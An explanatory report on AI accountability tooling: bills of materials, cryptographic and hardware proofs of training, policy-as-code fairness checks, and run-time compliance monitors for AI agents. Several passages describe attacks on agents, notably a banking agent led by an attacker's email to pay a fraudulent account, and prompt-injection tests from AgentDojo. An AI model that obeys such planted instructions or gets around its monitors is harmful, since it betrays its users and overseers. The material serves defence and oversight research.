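A bill of materials can list only what someone has documented. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much is documented for models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. From a list of 2.9 million models, they kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and used an OWASP tool to generate a CycloneDX bill for each from its public page. The average bill scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.7.

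| Information in the generated bill | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

Some of these figures probably reflect the tool as much as the publishers' documentation. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear. A publisher who names a dataset only in running text may also count as having named none. On the other hand, the study checked whether a field had content, not whether the content was true. A dataset's name without a version or hash would count in full, so the share of models a program could trace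 to exact training files is probably well below 39%.

Publishers who linked to a research paper were much more likely to name a dataset than those who didn't (64.93% against 35.35%), so the main obstacle seems to be habit and incentive. An earlier study by Pepe and colleagues, cited by Erfan and colleagues, also found that Hugging Face models came with little information about their training datasets. The CV-screening company's records may therefore be excellent from the day it downloads the base model but nearly empty before that.

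### Proving how a model was trained or tested

A customer who reads a signed record still has to trust the signer. An auditor can remove that need by repeating the training and comparing the resulting weights. However, different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, and over many steps the differences can grow until two correct runs produce different weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) addresses this problem, but its method requires a trusted auditor with access to the training data and enough computing power to train the model again.

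A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify the result of a calculation on a company's confidential data or model weights without seeing them. The company first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the data or weights without revealing them. It then produces a mathematical proof that the stated calculation on them gave the stated result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request other calculations on the same data, such as the share of applications from women.

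The difficulty is computing time, since the proof must cover every training step. A comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 102 days. Other designs are much faster. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites zkDL, which takes under a second per step for an eight-layer network of about the same size. But a base model with 8 billion weights is about 800 times larger than either network.

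Fine-tuning may be easier to prove, because some methods leave the base model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that such proofs take 17 to 31 seconds per step, or roughly five to nine hours for 1,000 steps. If other researchers confirm that figure, a company like the one in the example could feasibly produce proofs of fine-tuning.

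Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving only how the finished model performs. The company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot tune the model to them. It then proves the model's score on those texts. For a text of 512 tokens, they estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They added up separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic numbers to get these estimates, so a complete run could take longer. At the larger size, a thousand such texts would take one GPU about 36 hours. The proof does not cover the training data, so a model trained on stolen applications could pass.

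Trusted hardware adds far less overhead, and newer GPUs can now be part of the protected environment, which fills one of the gaps in Atlas. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models of 41 and 43 billion weights on one machine with eight GPUs. Protection made training 10% to 13% slower, or 24% slower with a less precise number format. Running a finished model was 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% slower with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and did not measure attestation time or training across several machines. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protection reduced output by 18% to 21% on an older GPU.

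The same hardware can certify an evaluation. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025), the company and an auditor load the encrypted model and the encrypted tests into a protected environment, which runs the tests and signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When somebody later uses the model, the hardware can sign each answer to show that it came from the audited model. The researchers tested this on CPUs with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar CPUs without protection and $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so an audit of the compressed model is only approximate evidence about the full one.

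These methods replace trust in the company with trust in the chip maker and in the physical security of the machine. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that sign attestations on Intel and AMD systems, and could use them to make unprotected AI programs appear protected. The attack requires physical access, which a company has if it trains models on its own servers. Its attestations are therefore weaker evidence than those from a data centre run by somebody with no stake in the result.

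### Withdrawing a dataset

Suppose the CV-screening company has 40,000 applications from its own customers and another 25,000 that it bought from a job board. Two years later, the job board admits it had no right to sell them and demands that the company stop using them. By then the company has made five releases.

| Release | How the company made it | Link to the job-board data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Fine-tuned the base model on both datasets | Direct |
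| 2.0 | Fine-tuned release 1.0 again on newer customer data | Inherited from release 1.0 |
| 3.0 | Fine-tuned the base model on customer data only | None recorded |
| 4.0 | Fine-tuned the base model on customer data that release 1.0 had scored | Through the scores |
| 5.0 | Fine-tuned the base model on customer data, then tested it on the job-board data | Testing only |

With complete records, a program can start from the dataset's hash and follow the links forward. Within seconds it would find releases 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 and 5.0, the files to isolate and the employers who use them. It would find release 4.0 only if the company had recorded which model produced the scores. The G7 elements cover this case, since they include the method used to create synthetic data. Release 5.0 was not trained on data from the job board's applicants, but its declared accuracy depends on that data, so the company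 may have to measure it again.

The entry for release 3.0 reads "none recorded", which is a weaker claim than "none". If some of the same applications were on the public web, the base model may have learned from them, and only its publisher could know. Akgül and colleagues note that testing a finished model cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a particular record was in its training data.

The records also do not show how much the job-board data shaped a model's behaviour. This data made up 38% of the examples for release 1.0, but its share of the examples does not determine its influence. Thousands of near-identical applications for warehouse jobs might change little, while the only 50 applications from midwives could largely determine how the program ranks midwives. To measure the effect, the company could retrain release 1.0 without the job-board data and compare the rankings. Because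 training involves chance, it would need several runs with and without the data to tell a real difference from random variation. That is practical for a fine-tuned model but usually not for a base model, which is far more expensive to train.

The company also cannot tell from its records alone whether its use of the data was lawful. The records may include the licence and the date of purchase, so its lawyers know which terms applied. But a field marked "commercial use permitted" accurately copies the licence even though the job board had no right to grant it. Lawyers, and perhaps a court or a data-protection authority, would have to decide whether deleting the dataset is enough or whether the company must also withdraw releases 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0.

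A request from a single applicant can be harder to handle than the loss of a whole dataset, because the hash of a file with 25,000 applications does not identify the applicants. The company therefore also needs an index of the people in each version of the dataset, and that index is itself personal data.

### When the model belongs to another firm

So far the company has had a copy of the base model, but many firms send each request over the internet to a model on a supplier's computers. They never receive the weights, so they cannot hash them, check a signature on them or inspect a training record. Under the G7 guidance, anyone preparing a bill of materials without the model file should mark its hash as "unknown", and the description of the system's data flows should list outside services. A bill can therefore follow the guidance without identifying the most important component.

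Article 53 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content and to give firms that build on the models technical documentation, including the type and origin of the training data. These documents describe the data in general terms, so if the job board asked whether its 25,000 applications had been used to train a supplier's model, the CV-screening company could only pass the question on to the supplier.

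The supplier could also change the model without notice. Liang and colleagues describe the risk that a service silently substitutes a cheaper or weaker model for the one it advertises. The company can ask for a fixed version, log the version name returned with each answer and require notice of changes in the contract, but it still has to trust the supplier. Signed answers like those Schnabl and colleagues propose would let the company check for itself whether the model had changed, if the supplier agreed to run the model on suitable hardware and publish the model's hash.

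Employers who use the CV-screening program as an online service are in the same position. To trace a ranking back to its data, they depend on the screening company's records, which depend on the model supplier's. Even with a contractual right to see the screening company's records, employers cannot get information that the model supplier never gave that company.

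## Checks written as code and run during development

A signed training record can prove which data went into a model, but a model with perfect records may still discriminate or make too many mistakes. The provider therefore also has to test the data and the model against the law's requirements, and software can run many of these tests during development. Policy as code means writing the tests in a form that software can run, storing them with the rest of the system's code, and running them each time developers train the model.

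### From a legal requirement to a control

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their training data for bias. A program can't check that requirement as written, so the compliance team first has to turn it into controls, each a single requirement with a pass condition. The table shows one control for a credit-scoring program, from *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026).

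| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Examine the training data for bias (Article 10) |
| Risk | Gender discrimination in credit approval |
| Metric | Disparate impact: the lower group's rate of a favourable outcome, divided by the higher group's |
| Operator | At least |
| Threshold | 0.80 |
| Consequence of failure | Stop the training run |

The Act supplies only the first row. People chose the rest, and another provider could reasonably measure the difference between the two rates instead of their ratio, or send a warning instead of stopping the run.

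Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte, the paper's first author, founded Venturalitica, the Spanish company that produced the software in the paper. His three co-authors, from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, declare no competing interests. Venturalitica promises in its *60-Second Quickstart* that the method "turns compliance into a deterministic engineering problem". The method is deterministic in that the same data and the same control always give the same result, but somebody can still choose the wrong control, as the company's own example illustrates.

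### OSCAL and the 16 added properties

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues write their controls in OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which the US standards agency NIST developed for cybersecurity. Their paper describes six types of OSCAL document, all of them structured files that programs can read and compare. A catalog lists controls, and a profile selects those that apply to a particular kind of system. A component definition describes how a product implements them. An assessment plan sets out what to test and when, assessment results record the outcomes, and a plan of action lists the failures that still need fixing.

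Australia's Signals Directorate already publishes its security manual in OSCAL, according to *Software Security Mapping Framework* (2025), and Germany's cybersecurity agency does the same with its basic security catalogue. However, *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) points out that OSCAL's assessment documents describe tasks for people, whereas automated checking needs instructions a machine can execute. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues try to close this gap for AI with 16 additional properties for controls.

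| Purpose | Properties |
|---|---|
| What to calculate and compare | Metric; operator; threshold; target (system, dataset or model) |
| When and how to test | Lifecycle phase (training, validation, monitoring or incident); method (automated, manual or hybrid); time window |
| What a failure means | Severity; enforcement mode (block, warn or monitor) |
| Links to the organisation's records | Risk; risk treatment; policy; objective |
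| Reasons for the pass condition | Risk acceptance criteria; justification of the threshold; record of consultation with stakeholders |

The links let a reader work back from a failed test to the reason for having it. In the paper's example, the reader can trace a ratio of 0.65 to a planned treatment (reweighting the data), then to the risk of gender discrimination, the objective of fair credit decisions and finally a company policy.

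A control can also apply to more than one phase. The same fairness limit might cover the training data, the finished model's predictions and live decisions after release, although the researchers built only the part that runs before release. Their design covers Articles 9 to 15 but not the organisational duties in Article 17.

Existing OSCAL tools ignore properties they do not recognise, so the additions don't make a file unreadable. But these tools will also ignore an instruction to stop training, so a provider needs software that supports the additions. The researchers checked their results files against NIST's official schema, a formal description of the fields a file may contain. That check covers only form, so a results file with a threshold mistyped as 0.08 instead of 0.80 would still be valid.

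### What a training run leaves behind

The design has three layers. The policy layer consists of the control files, the evidence layer records what happens during training, and the enforcement layer calculates the metrics and reacts to failures. A run goes as follows:

1. A compliance officer writes the controls in a policy file.
2. A developer adds two commands to the training script. One starts the recording. The other names the data and the policy file, and specifies which column of the data holds each characteristic, such as age.
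3. Seven recorders, which the researchers call probes, collect evidence while the script runs.
4. For each control, the enforcement engine finds the right formula in a library of 104, calculates the value and compares it with the threshold.
5. If a control fails, the engine adds a risk to the results and an open item to the plan of action. Depending on the enforcement mode, it then stops the run, sends a warning or just logs the failure.

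In the credit-scoring test, the run produced the assessment results, a plan of action with one open item, an analysis of the training script, hashes of the data, and a bill of materials listing 12 software dependencies. It also recorded the hardware used (four processors and a peak of 2.1 gigabytes of memory) and an estimated 0.002 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions. An auditor therefore gets measurements from the run, whereas many companies could offer only a report compiled months later.

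The bundle is easy to misread because the program silently skips controls whose inputs are missing, according to Venturalitica's *Policy Authoring Guide*. A developer who forgets to supply the model's predictions could therefore see no failures because the model was never tested. Venturalitica's *API Reference* describes a strict mode that raises an error instead. It is off by default on a developer's own computer and switches on in automated build systems. An auditor should compare the number of results with the number of controls in the policy file before looking at the values.

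The files are stored in a folder on the provider's own computer. The *Quickstart* calls them "immutable", but the paper mentions no signature or outside copy. A developer could also run the training ten times and keep only the folder from the run that passed.

The software can then use a language model to draft the technical documentation from the recorded files. The sample draft in the *Quickstart* gives the age disparity as 0.36, but the run on the same page shows 0.286. The draft may date from an older version, but the mismatch is a reason to check generated documents against the results file.

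### Five controls for a credit-scoring model

The main test uses the German Credit dataset, a standard research dataset of 1,000 bank loans. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected edition, *South German Credit* (2019), the loans date from 1973–1975, and borrowers kept to the contract in 700 cases (good credits) and did not in 300 (bad credits). Cilla Ugarte and colleagues applied three controls to the data and two to a simple statistical model they trained on it.

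| Control | Value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of good and bad credits in the data | 0.429 | above 0.20 | Pass |
| Disparate impact by gender in the data | 0.818 | above 0.80 | Pass |
| Disparate impact by age in the data | 0.286 | above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender difference in the model's predictions | 0.012 | below 0.10 | Pass |

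The age failure would have stopped the run if the control had been in blocking mode. The researchers let training continue and left the problem for a later round.

The severity of the age problem depends on how the borrowers are grouped. Venturalitica's *Level 1*, a tutorial with the same controls and values, describes the metric as a ratio for "raw age" and feeds it a column of ages in years. If the program treats every year of age as a separate group, a handful of borrowers of the same age can determine the result. Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data* sorts the borrowers into five age bands. Its percentages imply that 110 of the 190 borrowers aged 25 or under had good credit (57.9%), compared with 21 of the 28 aged 60 to 64 (75%). These are the lowest and highest rates of the five bands, and the ratio between them is 0.77. That would pass the tutorial's threshold of 0.50 for age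 but fail the 0.80 threshold it uses for gender. The tutorial gives no reason for treating age more leniently.

The balance control has a smaller flaw. According to the tutorial, "rejected loans" must make up at least 20% of the dataset. Bad credits make up 30%, but the program reported 0.429, which is the 300 bad credits divided by the 700 good ones. A dataset with 17 bad credits in every 100 would score 0.205 (17 ÷ 83) and pass, although it breaks the rule as written. The dataset also contains no rejected loans, since everyone in it received credit.

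The researchers reduced the model's gender difference by reweighting the training data. Each borrower gets a weight of P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y), where g is the borrower's gender and y the outcome. Researchers usually read the dataset as covering 310 women, 109 of them with bad credit, and 690 men. Women with bad credit make up 10.9% of all borrowers. If gender and outcome were unrelated, they would make up 9.3% (31% × 30%), so each of them gets a weight of 0.093 / 0.109, or about 0.85. Women with good credit get about 1.08. After weighting, both genders have the same 30% share of bad credits, and the model no longer learns the difference between them.

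The two controls on the model are weak, though. A program that predicted good credit for everyone would be useless to a bank, but it would pass both tests because it would be right for 70% of the dataset and show no gender difference.

### Three answers to the same gender test

The gender control passed at 0.818, just above its threshold of 0.80. To help auditors, the paper also reports the rates behind the test, a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. The paper notes that the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger is 0.787, which would fail the control.

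"Positive" here means bad credit. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 109 defaults among the 310 women and 191 among the 690 men, which gives 35.16% and 27.68%. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) also describes these figures as the shares of bad customers. The rates of good credit are 64.84% for women (201 of 310) and 72.32% for men (499 of 690), and their ratio is 0.90.

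| Outcome and groups compared | Lower rate | Higher rate | Ratio | At a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit, men and women | 27.68% | 35.16% | 0.787 | Fail |
| Good credit, women and men | 64.84% | 72.32% | 0.897 | Pass |
| Good credit, two codes for marital status and sex | 60.00% | 73.36% | 0.818 | Pass |

The first two rows describe the same loans. The gap between men and women is about 7.5 percentage points in both, but that is a larger share of 35% than of 72%. The dataset's makers oversampled bad credits. If only 5% of the loans had gone bad, with the same pattern between the groups, the ratio would be about 0.98 for good credit and 0.72 for bad credit, so the two versions of the test would disagree even more.

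Good credit is the sensible choice here because it stands in for getting a loan, and the rule behind the threshold compares how often groups obtain a benefit. But a person has to make that choice and write it down, because the column contains only ones and twos, and none of the 16 properties records which value favors the applicant.

Neither of these ratios is the reported 0.818, which seems to come from the third row. In the tutorial, the developer sets the program to read gender from column 9 of the data, "Personal status and sex", which combines sex with marital status. The *API Reference* explains that the program passes this column directly to the formula. Penn State's percentages imply that 30 of the 50 borrowers with the first of the column's four codes had good credit, as did 402 of the 548 with the third. These are the lowest and highest rates among the four codes, and their ratio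 is 0.818. *Group Fairness Metrics* describes this method of summarising several groups by reporting the smallest ratio between any two of them.

This is an inference because the paper doesn't show the calculation, but the figures match to three decimal places. Penn State labels the first code as divorced or separated men and the third as married or widowed men. If the inference is right, the gender control compared one group of men with another.

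Binding the control to a proper gender column would not help, because the dataset has none. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that sex "cannot be recovered from the variable", since single men and women who are not single share the second code. The 310 "women" in the first two rows of the table are the borrowers with that code, so they include an unknown number of men. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traces the mistake to the original documentation and reports that fairness researchers kept using the column for years after the correction. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still derives male and female groups from it. The only sound result for this control would have been that the question cannot be answered from this dataset.

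The faulty link was in the developer's script. In the tutorial, the compliance officer sets the requirement and the developer matches it to a column, so neither can act alone. The tutorial presents this division of work as a safeguard, but here it probably made the error harder to see. The officer's policy file contains the word "gender" and the number 0.8, which both look fine, and the meaning of column 9 appears only in the code and the dataset's documentation. Someone who understands both the requirement and the data has to review the match before anybody relies on the result.

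### A threshold borrowed from US employment law

The 0.80 comes from the four-fifths rule, a guideline that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies to hiring. In *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the example of a procedure that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 74%, which is below four-fifths, so under the guideline the procedure would count as having a disparate impact on Black applicants.

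Cilla Ugarte and colleagues apply the four-fifths threshold to European credit, and to past borrowers' repayment records, which are not selection decisions. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to this kind of borrowing, arguing that responsible-AI researchers have detached the rule from the legal setting that gave it meaning and then assumed that it applies elsewhere. The terminology adds to the confusion. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* notes that people sometimes use "disparate impact", a term from US law, to mean equal selection rates, and *Group Fairness Metrics* describes that measure as only "very loosely inspired" by American and European discrimination law. European courts also consider whether a difference is justified, which a ratio cannot express.

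The 16 properties include a field for justifying the threshold. In the paper's sample control, this field contains "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)". That is more than most test scripts offer, because a reviewer can see where the number came from and what to challenge. But the program accepts any text in the field, and this reference, though accurate, doesn't explain why a US hiring guideline should determine whether European loan data are acceptable. The links between records don't explain this either, because in the paper's example they lead up to a company policy that consists of the four-fifths rule itself.

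Providers can also leave the field out. The *Policy Authoring Guide* lists only the metric, threshold and operator as required for every control, and the policy files in Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle* give no justification for any of the five thresholds.

With a fixed limit, a single case in a small group can also change the result. Of the 50 borrowers with the first status code, 30 had good credit. If one more had defaulted, the share with good credit would have been 58%, the ratio would have been 0.79, and the gender control would have failed. A provider that uses such a ratio should at least set a minimum group size and report how much the result could vary by chance.

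The number matters less if a provider treats a failure as a reason to investigate and a pass as one piece of evidence among several. Policy as code helps with that because the controls are kept in version control. If somebody lowers the age threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 the night before release, the history shows who did it and when, and the reviewer then has to ask why.

### COMPL-AI: the same approach for language models

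Controls like these suit a program with one task and one table of data. A general-purpose language model has no single task, so its evaluators use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring method. The *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) interprets the AI Act's provisions as technical requirements, matches each requirement to existing benchmarks and uses them to evaluate 12 language models.

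*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes the hierarchy. The top level consists of the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as human agency and technical robustness. COMPL-AI sorts the Act's legal requirements under these headings, derives technical requirements from them, and assigns about 27 benchmarks. For Article 15, the route looks roughly like this:

| Legal aim | Technical requirement | Example of a benchmark |
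|---|---|---|
| Consistent performance | Robustness | BoolQ Contrast Set: yes-or-no questions about a text, with small edits that change the right answer |
| Protection against manipulation | Resilience to attack | LLM RuLES: whether the model keeps to its given rules when a user tries to talk it out of them |

As with the credit controls, people made each of these connections between tests and legal requirements. A model that handles edited yes-or-no questions well is robust in one respect, and somebody chose to use that as the measure of the whole legal requirement. Unlike the credit example, COMPL-AI is open source, so a critic can see the choice and propose a better test.

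In the 2024 results, none of the 12 models met all the requirements. Current models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence about them. It was also not a legal finding, because a language model falls under Articles 9 to 15 only when a provider builds it into a product with a high-risk use. If the CV-screening company chose a base model with an excellent COMPL-AI score, it would still have to test how its own program ranks applicants, because the company's fine-tuning and instructions could change the model's behaviour.

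The framework's findings about benchmarks are likely to stay relevant longer than its scores. The paper concluded that the benchmarks had critical shortcomings and that some requirements needed much deeper tests. It also noted that model makers might demonstrate better compliance if they gave regulators information they now keep private.

The largest gap in COMPL-AI is human agency, for which it has no technical requirement and therefore no benchmark. A report based only on its benchmark suite would not cover Article 14, which deals with human oversight. Oversight depends on the workplace as much as on the model, so a provider could study it by giving recruiters some rankings that contain deliberate mistakes and checking whether they notice.

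## Monitors that check each action of a deployed system

Tests before release cover only the situations that testers thought of. A deployed AI agent chooses its own tools, fills in their inputs and words its own replies, so it can obey the law in one conversation and break it in the next, even if nobody has changed the code, the instructions or the model. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) argue in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* that compliance therefore needs checking while the agent runs. A run-time monitor is a program that checks each action as it happens and can record, alter or block it.

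### The monitoring loop

Kahani and colleagues built a monitor called C-Trace, which checks agents against part of the GDPR. It repeats five steps:

1. It intercepts each event, such as a customer's message, a tool call or the agent's reply.
2. It labels the event with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purpose it serves.
3. It tests the labelled event against the rules, taking earlier events into account.
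4. It forwards the event, redacts it (for example, by removing a date of birth that the tool doesn't need) or blocks it.
5. It records the event and the verdict.

The agent continues from a history without the blocked events, but the audit log keeps them, so a reviewer can see what the agent attempted as well as what it did.

A monitor that can only block actions cannot help when a required action never happens, such as when a shop ignores a customer's deletion request. In *Enforcing the GDPR*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić therefore designed a monitor that can also cause some events, such as an overdue erasure. It can only observe others, such as consent, which has to come from the customer.

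A monitor provides weak evidence if the system it monitors can alter or bypass it, so *VIGIL* (2026), another design for agents, calls for a "trusted, unbypassable component".

### Filters that see one message and monitors that remember

Many safety tools are filters that check one message or tool call at a time. A filter can block a reply that contains a card number, but it cannot detect whether a customer agreed to something ten messages earlier.

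Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe two example runs of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The legitimate run pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, while the other pays an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. The final call alone does not show which payment is fraudulent, but a monitor that keeps a record of the session can apply the rule "pay only accounts that appear in earlier account data".

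Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators like "once" (at some earlier time) and "since" to ordinary logic. The program MonPoly reads a formula and a time-stamped log and lists every violation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies similar ordering rules while the model is still generating the tool call. Simple temporal logic can express "approval before deletion", but it cannot do arithmetic. *SoK* (2026) points out that a limit on an error rate over a month is easier to write in a richer language that supports arithmetic.

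Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, to measure what memory adds. On the banking tasks, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs. The rule about known accounts caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 6 of the harmless runs. The sample of harmless runs is small, but in a pool of 700 harmless banking runs, switching from the first rule to the second removed 75 false alarms and added none.

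Memory is useful only if the record contains the relevant history. The researchers also tried five general rules, such as "no irreversible action without an earlier approval". These caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, too many for automatic blocking. None of the 6,899 recorded runs contained an approval, because AgentDojo's users speak only once, at the start. The rules therefore flagged every risky kind of action. In τ-bench, where agents must ask before they change anything, 52.5% of runs contained a permission before the change. Rules about approval are therefore useful only if the agent has to ask first and the deployer logs the answer.

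### C-Trace's four rules

C-Trace covers four GDPR principles. In the formulas below, D(i) stands for the kinds of personal data in event i, and P(i) for its purposes. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is", ∈ "is in", ⊆ "is contained in", ∅ "nothing", ∧ "and", ¬ "not" and ⇒ "implies".

| Principle | Rule in words | Rule in logic (slightly simplified) |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | An event that uses personal data for a purpose needs an earlier consent to that purpose, unless the purpose is exempt. | ∀i, ∀p ∈ P(i): D(i) ≠ ∅ ∧ p ∉ Exempt ⇒ ∃j < i: Consent(j, p) |
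| Purpose limitation | Every purpose must be on the declared list. | ∀i: P(i) ⊆ Declared |
| Data minimisation | A tool call may contain only data that at least one of its purposes needs. | ∀i: ToolCall(i) ⇒ D(i) ⊆ all the data in Needed(p) for p ∈ P(i) |
| Erasure | After an erasure request from person s, no later event may disclose that person's identity. | ∀i, ∀j > i: Erasure(i, s) ⇒ ¬Discloses(j, s) |

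Exempt purposes are those that the operator bases on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that doesn't require consent.

The paper's main example is a shop assistant. The shop's policy file declares three purposes: support, sales and marketing. Support and sales need an email address and an order number, while marketing needs only the email address. The file also assigns each tool to a purpose and exempts support from consent.

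A customer asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order by email address and order number and pays the refund, and every rule passes. The customer then writes that they agreed to marketing the day before and asks the agent to sign them up. The agent calls the marketing-email tool, the ninth event in the session.

Marketing is a declared purpose, the call contains only an email address, and nobody has requested erasure, so the call passes three of the rules. For the consent rule, the monitor searches the first eight events for a recorded consent to marketing and finds none, so it blocks the call and logs the rule, the event number, the kind of data and the verdict. A filter that checked only the ninth event would have found a permitted tool with permitted data.

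C-Trace does not count the customer's statement as consent because it accepts consent only from the shop's own opt-in system. This prevents people from getting around the rule by persuading the agent. But if the customer did agree the day before and the shop failed to record it, the monitor blocks a lawful email, because it checks only the recorded consent.

### How C-Trace performed

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: the shop assistant, an airline customer service agent, a medical-records assistant and a bank's onboarding assistant. They ran each agent through 400 test dialogues, with 100 aimed at each rule. A program generated half of the dialogues, and the rest began with text from published collections of adversarial prompts. The researchers set the underlying model, GPT-4o mini, to carry out requests without refusing, so the results would measure only the monitor.

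With perfect labels, C-Trace let no violations through and flagged none of 400 harmless dialogues. The table compares it with two simple filters on the shop assistant.

| Violations let through, per 100 dialogues | Consent | Purpose | Minimisation | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 59 | 90 | 50 |
| Keyword filter | 100 | 58 | 0 | 47 |
| Presidio | 98 | 49 | 15 | 50 |
| C-Trace, perfect labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

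The keyword filter blocks any tool call containing data from a fixed list of sensitive types, such as dates of birth. This stops excessive collection, but it also blocked 98% of harmless dialogues at the bank, which needs dates of birth to verify customers' identities. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for recognising personal data, raised false alarms in at most 2% of harmless dialogues. Neither tool keeps track of what happened earlier in a session, so both missed nearly all the consent violations in the shop.

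C-Trace's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform in practice. The separate procedure that decided whether each violation had got through used the same record of events and the same policy file as the monitor, so with perfect labels the two were almost bound to agree. The score does show that the code applies the rules as written.

The researchers then randomly deleted data labels and counted the violations that C-Trace missed. In a separate test, they added false labels and counted the harmless dialogues it flagged. The table gives the worst result among the four agents.

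| Error rate | Violations missed after deleting labels | Harmless dialogues flagged after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | up to 12% | up to 16% |
| 25% | up to 33% | up to 24% |
| 50% | up to 60% | up to 54% |

When a label is missing, the monitor cannot identify the event as containing personal data, so it misses the violation. The false-alarm figures are rough because this test included only 50 harmless dialogues per agent. The 16% figure represents 8 of the 50 dialogues, and the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 29%.

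Real labelling errors could also be worse than random ones. A recogniser that works well in English might miss most addresses in Finnish, leaving all customers who write in Finnish with less protection. The experiment left the purpose labels untouched, so it did not measure what happens if the monitor mistakes marketing for support.

Testing an event against the rules was fast enough, taking a median of 1.8 microseconds, although a better labelling program would add time. Kahani and colleagues conclude that reliability depends more on the labels than on the rules.

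### Where legal decisions enter the rules

The researchers also asked a language model to judge 251 of the violations using the text of the GDPR, without showing it C-Trace's rules. Its judgments matched the test's verdicts in 88% of cases overall, with 100% agreement on erasure, 99% on data minimisation and 91% on purpose limitation, but only 71% on consent. The judge was GPT-4o mini, the same model that powered the agents, so even the higher agreement on the first three principles is not a strong check on the test's verdicts.

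Kahani and colleagues attribute the disagreement on consent to real ambiguity about when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent. Suppose the shop's agent sends a delivery notice that ends with a discount code. The policy file assigns the notification tool to support, which needs no consent, so the monitor could allow the message even though a lawyer might call it marketing. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt, in *On Purpose and by Necessity*, propose tying each purpose to a business process, so that auditors can compare how data is used with the steps of that process. This would make the decision easier to inspect, but someone would still have to decide whether the discount code belongs to the delivery process.

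Legal decisions also go into the list of necessary data. The French rail company SNCF Connect required customers buying tickets online to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". France's data-protection authority found no infringement in 2021, but in *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) the Court of Justice of the EU held that a customer's title is not necessary data for buying a ticket. If the company had run C-Trace with "title" on its list for ticket sales, the monitor would have passed every sale, even after the judgment, until somebody edited the list.

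Arfelt, Basin and Debois had earlier concluded, in *Monitoring the GDPR*, that software could not monitor data minimisation. They tried the rule "whatever an organisation collects, it must eventually use". No log can show a breach of that rule, because the organisation might still use the data later. The rule is also too strict, since it would forbid an airline from collecting emergency contacts that it never needs. C-Trace makes the principle checkable by replacing the word "necessary" with a list written in advance.

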